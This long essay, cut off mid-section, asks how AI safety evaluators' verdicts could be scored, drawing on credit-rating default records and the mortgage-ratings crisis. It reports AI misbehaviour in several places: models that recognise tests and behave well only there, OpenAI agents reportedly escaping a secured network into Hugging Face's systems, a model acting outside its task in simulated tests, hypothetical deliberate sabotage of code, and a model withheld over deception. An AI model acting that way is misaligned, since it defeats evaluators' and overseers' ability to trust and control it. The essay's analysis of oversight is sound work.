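# Judging AI safety evaluators when catastrophic failures are too rare to check them against

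## What would it mean to score an AI safety assessment after the fact?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers and outside bodies publish safety assessments, which are judgements of how dangerous these systems are or whether their safeguards are good enough. An assessment can come before release or while people are already using the system.

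The gravest assessments concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or acting against its developer's wishes and killing people. Nobody has a tally of such catastrophes to check the assessments against. Credit ratings, by contrast, can be checked. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay as promised, and years later anyone can count how many borrowers at each grade defaulted. Those counts helped to expose inflated ratings. Without such counts, an AI evaluator who grades too leniently might go unnoticed for longer than a lenient rating agency did, and how much longer depends partly on whether anyone can score an assessment at all.

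### Who assesses, and what a verdict looks like

Much of what the public knows about the risks of a frontier model comes from the company that built it. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic also writes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that the overall danger is at a particular level. An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that makes or reviews such assessments. Some are government bodies, like the UK AI Security Institute. Others are private, like METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about risk since October 2025.

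Evaluators' access varies widely. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer gives an evaluator access to its files, it typically does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluator's report.

The verdicts are short phrases backed by long arguments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's deployed models carried "very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned autonomous actions" that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. (A misaligned model is one that pursues ends its developer did not intend.) Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".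 Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", a change ITmedia covered in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*.

METR's latest verdict concerns a different danger, that AI systems could take over AI research and development and so make the other risks grow faster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed "that catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low", meaning the models Anthropic had on 15 July. They also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

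### Rewriting a verdict as a forecast

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of more than a millimetre of rain at Heathrow tomorrow has stated a probability, an event and a period. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can tell how good they are, whereas a forecaster who says only that rain is unlikely can't be shown to be wrong. A forecast about an AI system must also state the conditions under which it applies, because the developer can change the system or its safeguards the day after the assessment.

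METR's phrase about the July models names the models and a class of harm. It leaves open the number, the closing date and the conditions. Here is one way to fill them in:

> If Anthropic keeps the safeguards it had when METR did its review, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that, between 5 November 2026 and 4 November 2027, AI research by the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 will contribute substantially to a single event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

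Most of that is invented. METR wrote "low" in its verdict, not "1 in 100", and another reader could take "low" to mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, which differ by a factor of 500. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" on misalignment has the same problem, because readers can tell that the risk rating rose but have to guess by how much.

The threshold for the size of the event comes from California law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* summarizes the law as defining a catastrophe as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. METR may have had something much larger in mind. "Contribute substantially" echoes Anthropic's 2025 wording and is the hardest part to settle. A death toll is fairly easy to establish, but somebody would have to judge whether research that a model did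 months earlier played a substantial part in causing the event, and do so during a bitter dispute over liability.

The claim also needs a scoring period. In November, METR wrote in the past tense about models of mid-July. Sixteen weeks had passed by then, and the reviewers could see what had not happened. Counting those weeks would give METR credit for predicting what was already known, so the rewritten version starts on the day of publication. That turns a judgement about July into a forecast, which METR may not have intended.

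If an assessment doesn't state the conditions it depends on, the evaluator takes the blame for whatever the developer changes later. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one fails. But an evaluator who attaches enough assumptions will be able to point to one that failed after any disaster, and the assessment will never be scored as wrong.

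The remark about the early warning threshold is better suited to scoring. A closer look at Anthropic's records might show whether the models had crossed it in July, without anyone having to wait for a catastrophe.

### Calibration and discrimination

If evaluators did write forecasts in full, it would be worth measuring both their calibration and their discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the cases to which an evaluator gives a 10% chance of failure should fail. Discrimination is the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones, whatever the absolute probabilities.

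An invented example shows how the two can differ. Three evaluators assess the same 200 systems. A year later, 20 of the 100 riskier systems have failed, as have 2 of the 100 safer ones.

| Evaluator | Forecast for each riskier system | Forecast for each safer system | Failures implied | Failures that occurred | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 22 | 22 | good | good |
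| B | 11% | 11% | 22 | 22 | good | none |
| C | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2 | 22 | ten times too low | good |

B gets the average right but is useless for choosing between systems. C ranks the systems exactly as A does, so a customer who only wants to know which of two models is riskier would do as well with C as with A. But a government deciding whether anyone should release the riskier model at all would do very badly with C.

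Verbal scales like "very low" and "low" are mostly rankings. Credit grades are too, but the record of defaults gives each grade a frequency, so people can eventually spot a rater with C's habits. The table has 22 failures, but if it covered only one system for one year without a failure, nobody could tell A, B and C apart by results.

### One bad outcome, several explanations

C's numbers are too low, but that alone does not make C lenient. Leniency is a systematic tendency to report less risk than the evidence supports. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the catastrophe happens. The evaluator may have made an honest error, or no error at all, since things with a 1% chance happen one time in a hundred. It may have been incompetent and missed a fault that a better examiner would have found. It may have been deceived, either by a developer that held back results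 or by a model that behaved well because it recognised that it was in a test. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that this "evaluation awareness" may be more prevalent than the company believes. Or the evaluator may have seen enough to justify 5% and written 1%. Of these explanations, only the last counts as leniency, and only if the evaluator does it habitually.

When a catastrophe follows a low risk estimate, the catastrophe alone doesn't show whether the cause was honest error, incompetence, deception by the developer, or leniency by the evaluator. A long record of cases would help only somewhat. Honest errors should fall in both directions, so consistently low estimates count against that explanation. But incompetence probably also produces low estimates, because a poor examiner misses real faults more often than he imagines false ones, and a developer that deceives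 an evaluator will nearly always want to look safer than it is. Leniency differs from the other explanations because the evaluator's report doesn't match what it knew, and someone has to read the evaluator's evidence to find the mismatch.

Outsiders often can't check an assessment against the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially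 sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", he wrote. His reasons may well be good, but a reader who suspects METR of leniency still can't compare its conclusions with most of the evidence behind them.

Deception by the developer is no easier to rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out materially significant deception. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

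### The developer-pays incentive

Under a developer-pays arrangement, an AI company chooses and pays its own evaluator, much as bond issuers choose and pay their raters. A harsh verdict may lose the evaluator its next contract, and a developer with several options can choose the most lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond sellers shopping for ratings before 2008. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluations instead, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. In the same article, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

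That worry also applies to evaluators who charge no fee, because they still depend on the labs for access. METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Yet a METR staffer, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters. The terms of access can add to the pressure. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. None of this shows that METR is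 lenient, and its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that it isn't. Evaluators' incentives are a reason to check their assessments, but they don't show whether those assessments are accurate.

### Audit laws, bills and pledges at the end of 2026

At the start of 2026, American developers could choose whether to use outside assessors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of the auditing paper, said "There's no one forcing them" in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already provided for external evaluators to have free access to models that could pose systemic risks.

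California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, so older commentary that treats SB 813 as a failed bill is out of date. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, with requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of "independent verification organizations", and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

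Illinois's SB 315 would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a third party every year for a compliance audit. The legislature passed it in the spring, and by July Governor Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The analysis says the auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, the state of its internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest. An auditor could meet all these requirements without stating how likely a catastrophe is. The July text of California's SB 813 came a little closer, with a criterion on whether a system's level of risk is "appropriate", but that term would also need a number before anyone could score a judgment based on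 it. Audits of this sort may be worth having for other reasons, but as they stand they will not produce forecasts that anyone can score.

On 23 July, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require independent audits, among other things (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It had not passed by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, and that her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

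The companies' own promises are more recent and less binding. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. McCandlish described the work behind METR's November reports as separate from that pledge and well under way before it. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

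California may go further. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that include mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His expert panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, which would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. The recommendations need legislation, which California's lawmakers could begin proposing on 7 December.

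## How did default records expose lenient credit ratings?

Credit raters publish checks of their own grades against later defaults. Every year S&P Global, one of the three big raters along with Moody's and Fitch, takes the companies it had graded on 1 January of some past year, groups them by grade, and counts the defaults in each group since then. Researchers call such a group a cohort. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below, with plus and minus signs for intermediate steps. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade.

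Here is how the cohort of January 2020 had fared by the end of 2024, according to S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025):

| Grade on 1 January 2020 | Companies | Defaults by end of 2024 | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| AA | 324 | 0 | 0% |
| A | 1,431 | 0 | 0% |
| BBB | 1,823 | 10 | 0.5% |
| BB | 1,283 | 43 | 3.4% |
| B | 2,056 | 222 | 10.8% |
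| CCC and below | 236 | 151 | 64.0% |

The lower grades defaulted much more often, as they should. It's harder to say whether 10.8% is the right number for B. S&P describes its ratings as a rank order, so there is no promised default rate to compare it with, and the share of B companies that default within a year has ranged from 0.25% in 2007 to 13.84% in 1991. The test for leniency is whether bonds with a given grade default much more often than bonds with the same grade did in similar conditions, or than other kinds of bond with the same grade.

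How accurate a rater appears depends heavily on which of a company's grades is checked. Of the 130 companies that had a grade in January 2024 and defaulted that year, 97 were already at CCC or below. A rater can get much of that result by downgrading companies after their troubles become public. The first grade a company received is a harder test. Eight companies that S&P first graded AAA have defaulted since 1981, including General Motors and Eastman Kodak, on average 18 years after receiving that grade.

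Default records also depend on someone deciding what counts as a default. S&P counts missed payments and also distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets its creditors to accept something worth less than they were promised. These exchanges made up 59% of defaults in 2024, and S&P itself judges whether the borrower was distressed. But the creditors know what they gave up, so outsiders can dispute the count.

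Investors mostly use long-run average default rates. Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, relays the figures from S&P's next annual study, which runs to the end of 2025. Across about 45 years of data, an average of 0.41% of borrowers rated A- and 2.31% of those rated BBB- defaulted within five years.

### The accuracy ratio, with ten bonds

Raters summarise discrimination in a single figure, the accuracy ratio, which S&P calls the Gini ratio. It is 100% if all the defaults fall on the lowest-graded borrowers and 0% if the grades do no better than chance. Suppose two raters grade the same ten bonds, and two of the bonds default:

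| Position, riskiest first | Strict rater's grade | Lenient rater's grade | Defaulted? | Share of defaults so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B- | BB- | yes | 50% |
| 2 | B | BB | no | 50% |
| 3 | B+ | BB+ | no | 50% |
| 4 | BB- | BBB- | yes | 100% |
| 5 | BB | BBB | no | 100% |
| 6 | BB+ | BBB+ | no | 100% |
| 7 | BBB- | A- | no | 100% |
| 8 | BBB | A | no | 100% |
| 9 | BBB+ | A+ | no | 100% |
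| 10 | A- | AA- | no | 100% |

S&P plots the last column against the share of bonds counted so far. Random grades would give a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The line for these ten bonds has an area of 0.8, which is 0.3 better than chance. Perfect grades would have put the two defaulters in positions 1 and 2, giving an area of 0.9, or 0.4 better than chance. The accuracy ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75%.

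Counting pairs gives the same answer. Two defaulters and eight survivors make 16 pairs of one defaulter and one survivor. The grades rank the defaulter below the survivor in 14 pairs and above it in the other two, because the bond in position 4 defaulted while those in positions 2 and 3 survived. Fourteen minus two, divided by 16, is 75%.

Both raters score 75%, although the lenient one graded every bond three notches higher (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BB to BB+). The score measures only ranking, so it doesn't detect the leniency, as with evaluator C. Comparing default rates grade by grade would show that the lenient rater's BBB- bonds default as often as the strict rater's BB- bonds, but this comparison requires far more than ten bonds.

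S&P's corporate ratings have averaged an accuracy ratio of 83% over one year and 72% over five, which are good scores for ranking.

### Mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

The best-known inflated ratings were in structured finance. A bank pools thousands of loans, often mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one loses money only after all the others have been wiped out. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is built the same way from a pool of bonds, loans or tranches from earlier deals.

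This produced many top grades. Moody's gave its top grade, Aaa, to more than half of the structured securities it rated before the crisis, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010). By comparison, S&P had an AAA rating on 7 of the 6,815 companies in its study in January 2024. *The Credit Rating Crisis* followed the structured-finance tranches and corporate bonds that Moody's rated, in yearly cohorts from 1990. The table shows the paper's counts of Moody's rating changes beside S&P's corporate default rates.

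| Year | Structured-finance downgrades | Structured-finance upgrades | Average downgrade, in notches | Companies defaulting (S&P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,847 | 720 | 2.9 | 3.52% |
| 2003 | 2,515 | 699 | 3.1 | 1.88% |
| 2004 | 1,798 | 1,216 | 3.6 | 0.77% |
| 2005 | 874 | 2,202 | 2.5 | 0.60% |
| 2006 | 986 | 2,748 | 2.5 | 0.47% |
| 2007 | 8,109 | 2,990 | 4.7 | 0.37% |
| 2008 (rating changes to 22 September) | 36,880 | 1,269 | 5.6 | 1.79% |

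In an earlier draft, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, 500 of them by more than ten notches. Nearly a third of the tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had the top grade. Moody's later downgraded about 83% of the mortgage-backed tranches it had given that grade in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (Pollanen, 2026) repeats this figure.

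The size of the cuts matters more than their number. Recessions also bring many corporate downgrades. In 2002, Moody's downgraded 30% of its corporate bonds at least once, but the average cut was only 1.8 notches. If a rating starts out roughly right, bad news should move it only a little. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer from the five-notch cuts to structured ratings that those ratings were inflated from the start.

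Unlike a default, a downgrade is the rater's own decision, so a rater who hates admitting mistakes can put it off. In 2007 raters had little room to delay, because borrowers were visibly missing mortgage payments and the market had its own prices. The ABX indexes, launched in January 2006, tracked the cost of insuring mortgage securities against default. By 25 September 2008, the index for A-grade securities from the second half of 2006 stood at 8.54, on a scale that starts at about 100. Investors could see that the ratings were too lenient before the top tranches defaulted, because the underlying loans had started to fail first.

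### Leniency or a bad model?

All this shows that the grades were too high, but not that the raters knew it. Researchers have tried several ways to find out whether they did.

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs that sellers had shopped around for ratings by checking which of about 30,000 tranches the raters had downgraded by January 2008. Tranches with a single rater were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded, and those that only S&P had rated did worst. Shopping would produce this pattern, but the result depends on adjusting for the type of security and its year of issue. In the raw figures, single-rater tranches did better than the others, with 13% downgraded against 22% of those with three raters. Only about 6% of the tranches had a single rater, so shopping that shows up as a single rating can't explain the whole collapse.

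Most tranches had two or three ratings, but the extra ratings didn't help much. S&P and Moody's gave the same grade to 70% of the tranches they both rated. They may have agreed because they made the same mistake, or because each agency knew the seller could drop it.

Benmelech and Dlugosz put more weight on model error, though they call their evidence for it anecdotal. The raters' models underestimated how many loans would go bad at once. In the CDOs they examined, on average 70% of the underlying securities were backed by housing, and about three quarters dated from 2005 and 2006, so a fall in house prices hit most of them at once. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called that assumption "outdated and implausible" in 2005 and said it was no surprise that S&P dominated that market. The outcomes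 alone can't show whether keeping the assumption was an honest error or a way to win business.

Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) compared the size of the AAA tranche that a rater's own model supported with the size it actually approved. The rater often approved a larger tranche, and the CDOs with larger upward adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Analysts can properly overrule a model, since they may know things it leaves out, but if they had been using good information, the deals they favoured shouldn't have done worse. Of the studies here, this is the best evidence of leniency as distinct from model error, because it compares the rater's decisions with its own model's results. Default counts don't include those results, so the study needed separate access to them.

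In *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017) asked whether a grade means the same thing for different kinds of bond. They compared default rates by initial rating, accuracy ratios, and how often and how far ratings moved. They found large and lasting differences between broad classes of bond and among types of structured security. Differences in the raters' incentives and in the underlying risks explained the results best. Incentives therefore probably played a part, but this kind of comparison can't show which individual grades a rater knew to be too high.

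### Two to four years, most of them calm

How long the inflated grades lasted depends on when the inflation began. The mortgage-backed tranches of 2006, most of which Moody's later downgraded, began to be downgraded in the summer of 2007, so their grades lasted roughly six to eighteen months. Grades from early 2005 lasted about two and a half years. If the inflation began in 2003, when CDOs built from asset-backed securities turned mainly to subprime and similar mortgages, it lasted about four years. Two to four years is a reasonable estimate for the practice as a whole, though no study here measures it directly. Benmelech and Dlugosz break down the worst-hit tranches by year of issue, but they list more of them from 2008 than the total number of tranches they say were issued that year, so their breakdown can't show how long the inflated grades lasted.

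At the end of 2006, nothing in Moody's record suggested that its ratings were too lenient. In both 2005 and 2006, it had upgraded structured securities more than twice as often as it had downgraded them, which made its original ratings look too strict, if anything. Companies were doing well too, and a smaller share of them defaulted in 2007 than in any year since 1981. Moody's downgraded residential mortgage-backed securities 184 times from 2000 to 2006, and 13,492 times in the first nine months of 2008.

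Defaults stayed low mostly because house prices were rising. A borrower who couldn't keep up with the payments could sell the house or refinance, and the lender got its money back either way. Bad mortgages therefore performed almost as well as good ones until prices fell.

An early hint came from 2002 to 2004, when Moody's cut its ratings of structured securities by about three notches at a time, compared with fewer than two for corporate bonds. But hardly any of those cuts involved residential mortgage-backed securities, and downgrades had become rare again by 2005. The Wachovia analysts found a fault that year by reading a rater's assumptions, two years before the mass downgrades.

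### Why more calm years would not have helped

Pollanen argues in an April 2026 preprint that a longer record may not solve this problem, because more data from one economic regime is mostly informative about that regime. Before the crisis, the raters' figures came overwhelmingly from good times. Another million mortgages from a period of rising house prices would have made estimates of losses under rising prices very precise, but would have done little to show how many borrowers would default together once prices fell. Pollanen proves more generally that two models can match the same finite list of historical averages almost exactly and still differ without limit on the most extreme outcomes.

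He also calculates how well a rater must be able to tell good securities from bad ones before it can honestly promise AAA reliability. Let *p* be the share of candidate securities that would survive and *t* the share of AAA grades that must turn out to be right. Then the rater has to pass good securities more readily than bad ones by a factor of at least

> *t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Suppose half of the candidates are good, and the rater wants 999 out of 1,000 AAA grades to hold, which is about how corporate AAA bonds have done over five years. Good candidates must then be 999 times as likely as bad ones to get an AAA. Pollanen estimates that published credit-prediction models reach a factor of about 100 when they are set to be very selective. At that level, about 99% of the AAA grades would hold, so the rater would be wrong ten times as often as it had promised. Corporate bonds are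 an easier case, because nearly all the companies that seek an AAA rating are sound. If 99% of the candidates are good, the required factor falls to about 10.

The precise numbers are somewhat doubtful. Pollanen takes the factor of 100 from other people's models and an assumption about the shape of their scores, rather than measuring it for the raters. His reliability target comes from defaults, but he counts a CDO as failed once its rating drops to speculative grade, which is a much lower bar. His 50% figure for the share of good securities also relies on hindsight. In 2006 that share could have turned out to be nearly all of them or rather few, depending on whether house prices held up. This last objection supports his broader argument, because data from the calm years couldn't show how likely a nationwide fall in house prices was.

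Pollanen's present-day example is the collateralized loan obligation (CLO), a CDO made of company loans. No AAA tranche of a CLO has ever lost principal. But in early 2009 the loans behind these tranches covered only 85% of what investors were owed, down from 116%, and the tranches survived because the economy recovered. In June 2020 the AAA tranches in 12.5% of the CLOs that reported results failed S&P's own model test, but the raters relied on judgement instead of downgrading them. About 90% of such US loans also now lack the covenants that let lenders step in early, compared with about 20% in 2007. These figures, which Pollanen calls illustrative, are a reason not to treat the perfect record as proof that the AAA grades are right, though they don't show that the grades are wrong.

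### Credit grades that almost never get tested

A claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely resembles a top credit grade much more than a B, and there are few defaults to check top grades against. B grades look very easy to check next to AI safety assessments, because there are thousands of B-grade companies and about one in ten defaulted within five years. But none of the 1,763 companies that S&P graded A or better in January 2020 defaulted in the next five years. From those results alone, nobody could tell whether AAA was safer than A, or whether S&P had been lenient with any of these companies. In S&P's study, no investment-grade company defaulted within the year in 19 of the 44 years from 1981 to 2024.

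Ratings of governments are even harder to check against defaults, because there are fewer than 200 countries to rate and they rarely default. Greece had ratings in the A range for most of 2009 and defaulted in 2012, but one default isn't enough to tell whether the raters were lenient, unlucky, or misled by the false deficit figures that Greece had reported.

Raters made the opposite mistake with municipal bonds, which American cities, states and other public bodies sell. These bonds defaulted much less often than corporate bonds with the same grades, so the raters had been too harsh on them, and they remained so for decades. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their municipal grades to match the scale they used for other bonds. Incentives alone don't easily explain the harsh grades, because cities pay for their ratings just as companies do. The case also suggests that a default record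 doesn't correct errors by itself, since the raters took decades to act on this one.

The contrast with AI is therefore weaker than it first looks. Credit raters had a good record for ordinary companies, a misleading one for mortgage securities until 2007, and very little to go on for the safest borrowers. They still have one advantage over AI evaluators, which is that a rater that gives one company an AAA also rates thousands of weaker companies with similar methods, and those companies' defaults show whether the methods work at all. An evaluator who judges only the chance of catastrophe has no lower grades to learn from. But the raters' advantage is limited, since a good record with companies told investors very little about the same raters' grades for mortgages.

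## Why do AI failures leave no comparable record?

A bond default is easy to count. The bond's contract sets the payment dates, so a missed payment happens on a particular day, and the creditors notice. Each default is also the failure of one named borrower, and S&P knows how many companies it has graded, so it can report what share of them defaulted. AI failures usually lack most of these properties. For the worst failures, a good warning may also prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

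### What counts as a failure

A missed bond payment is a default under the bond's contract, whether or not a newspaper reports it, but no contract defines an AI failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three commonly cited public collections of AI incidents, each with its own definition of an incident. One of them, the AIAAIC repository, counts a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. That definition excludes harms that nobody reports and harms that build up slowly.

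The unit of counting is just as loosely defined. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search another of the collections, the AI Incident Database, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Nearly all of the 2025 total must come from entries that cover many conversations. From 2024 to 2025, failures therefore rose sixfold if counted by entry, but at least five thousandfold if counted by conversation.

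### Failures out of how many?

Calculating a failure rate requires both a count of failures and a measure of exposure, which is the number of cases, or the amount of use, in which a failure could have occurred. For most kinds of AI harm, data on use either don't exist or aren't public, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

Without those data, a raw count cannot separate how often use leads to harm from how much people use the systems and how readily they report harm. For example, recorded cases of some harm might rise from 20 to 60 in a year. If use also tripled, the rate of harm per use did not change. If use rose tenfold, the rate fell by 70%. If use stayed flat but journalists reported three times as large a share of cases, the rate did not change either.

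Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure from partial sources such as surveys and census figures, and declining to give an estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also rely on trends more than on levels, because a reporting bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. This is a sensible way to track self-harm linked to chatbots, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no trend to measure.

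It isn't even clear what to count as exposure to a catastrophe. Counting models, years of service, conversations or completed tasks could give very different rates from the same history. Figures for public use would also leave out what happens inside the developer. For example, *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, on the Swiss site s2pmag, reports that OpenAI agents in internal experiments left a secured network and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

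### Seven weeks in the lead

S&P can follow a company for five years because the company stays more or less the same, but frontier models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that pace, about 37 models would lead during the five years that S&P follows a cohort. METR's November review came out sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, more than twice as long as a typical lead.

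Those figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. A model that loses the lead can also stay in use for a long time, and its record continues. But by then the assessment of its successor probably matters most.

Pooling the results for successive models, as S&P does for companies, would work if the models were alike. But each new leading model scores higher than all its predecessors, so the earlier models' clean records are weak evidence about dangers that require more capability than they had. The mortgage raters had a similar problem because their long record came almost entirely from years when house prices were rising.

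### Late harm and shared blame

Between 2024 and 2026 the press reported several suicides by people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, many of them over thousands of messages. Lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the users' mental health problems. A suicide can have many causes, and even a court with the full transcript may struggle to decide how much the chatbot contributed. Mengesha and colleagues avoid that question by counting conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, instead of counting deaths. Bad responses are easier to count, but they are much less serious than deaths.

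Several companies can also share the blame for a failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It linked each incident to the company that provided the AI system and the one that deployed it, but left out suppliers of components, such as the general-purpose model inside a product. Adding the suppliers did not change the results. But including them would matter a great deal to anyone scoring an assessment of the general-purpose model, because failures in other companies' products would belong in the model's record.

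Delay makes attribution harder still. Suppose a model helps someone with one step in making a pathogen in 2026, newer models help with other steps, and the person releases it in 2029. Investigators might never learn which models had helped. If an assessment of the first model covered only one year, people would have accepted it as correct long before 2029. Some harm might never come to light. If a model deliberately put a security flaw into a company's software, the engineers who found it could easily take it for a colleague's mistake.

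### Private logs and recognised tests

When a borrower misses a payment, its creditors have the evidence. When an AI system fails, the best evidence is usually a log of what it did, which is held by the developer or the company using the system. Public databases of AI incidents contain no such logs, and no details of the system or the tools it could use, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss incidents the news doesn't cover, and *Whose Risks Count?* warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. New laws require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but mostly don't require the reports to be published. An evaluator with inside access could study the logs, but outsiders who want to know whether that evaluator is too lenient would then have to trust it.

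An evaluator can run thousands of tests and count the failures, but if a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, clean results are little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Borrowers can also mislead their examiners, as Greece did with its deficit figures, but Greece still had to pay its creditors or default, and either outcome would be on record.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The Hungarian news site Origo reports in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The tests involved no attacks on real systems. A model that could detect the simulation might act outside its task only there, or it might do the same to a real company. We can't tell which from the number of failures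 in the simulation.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In late September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release because the model failed to meet safety standards, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

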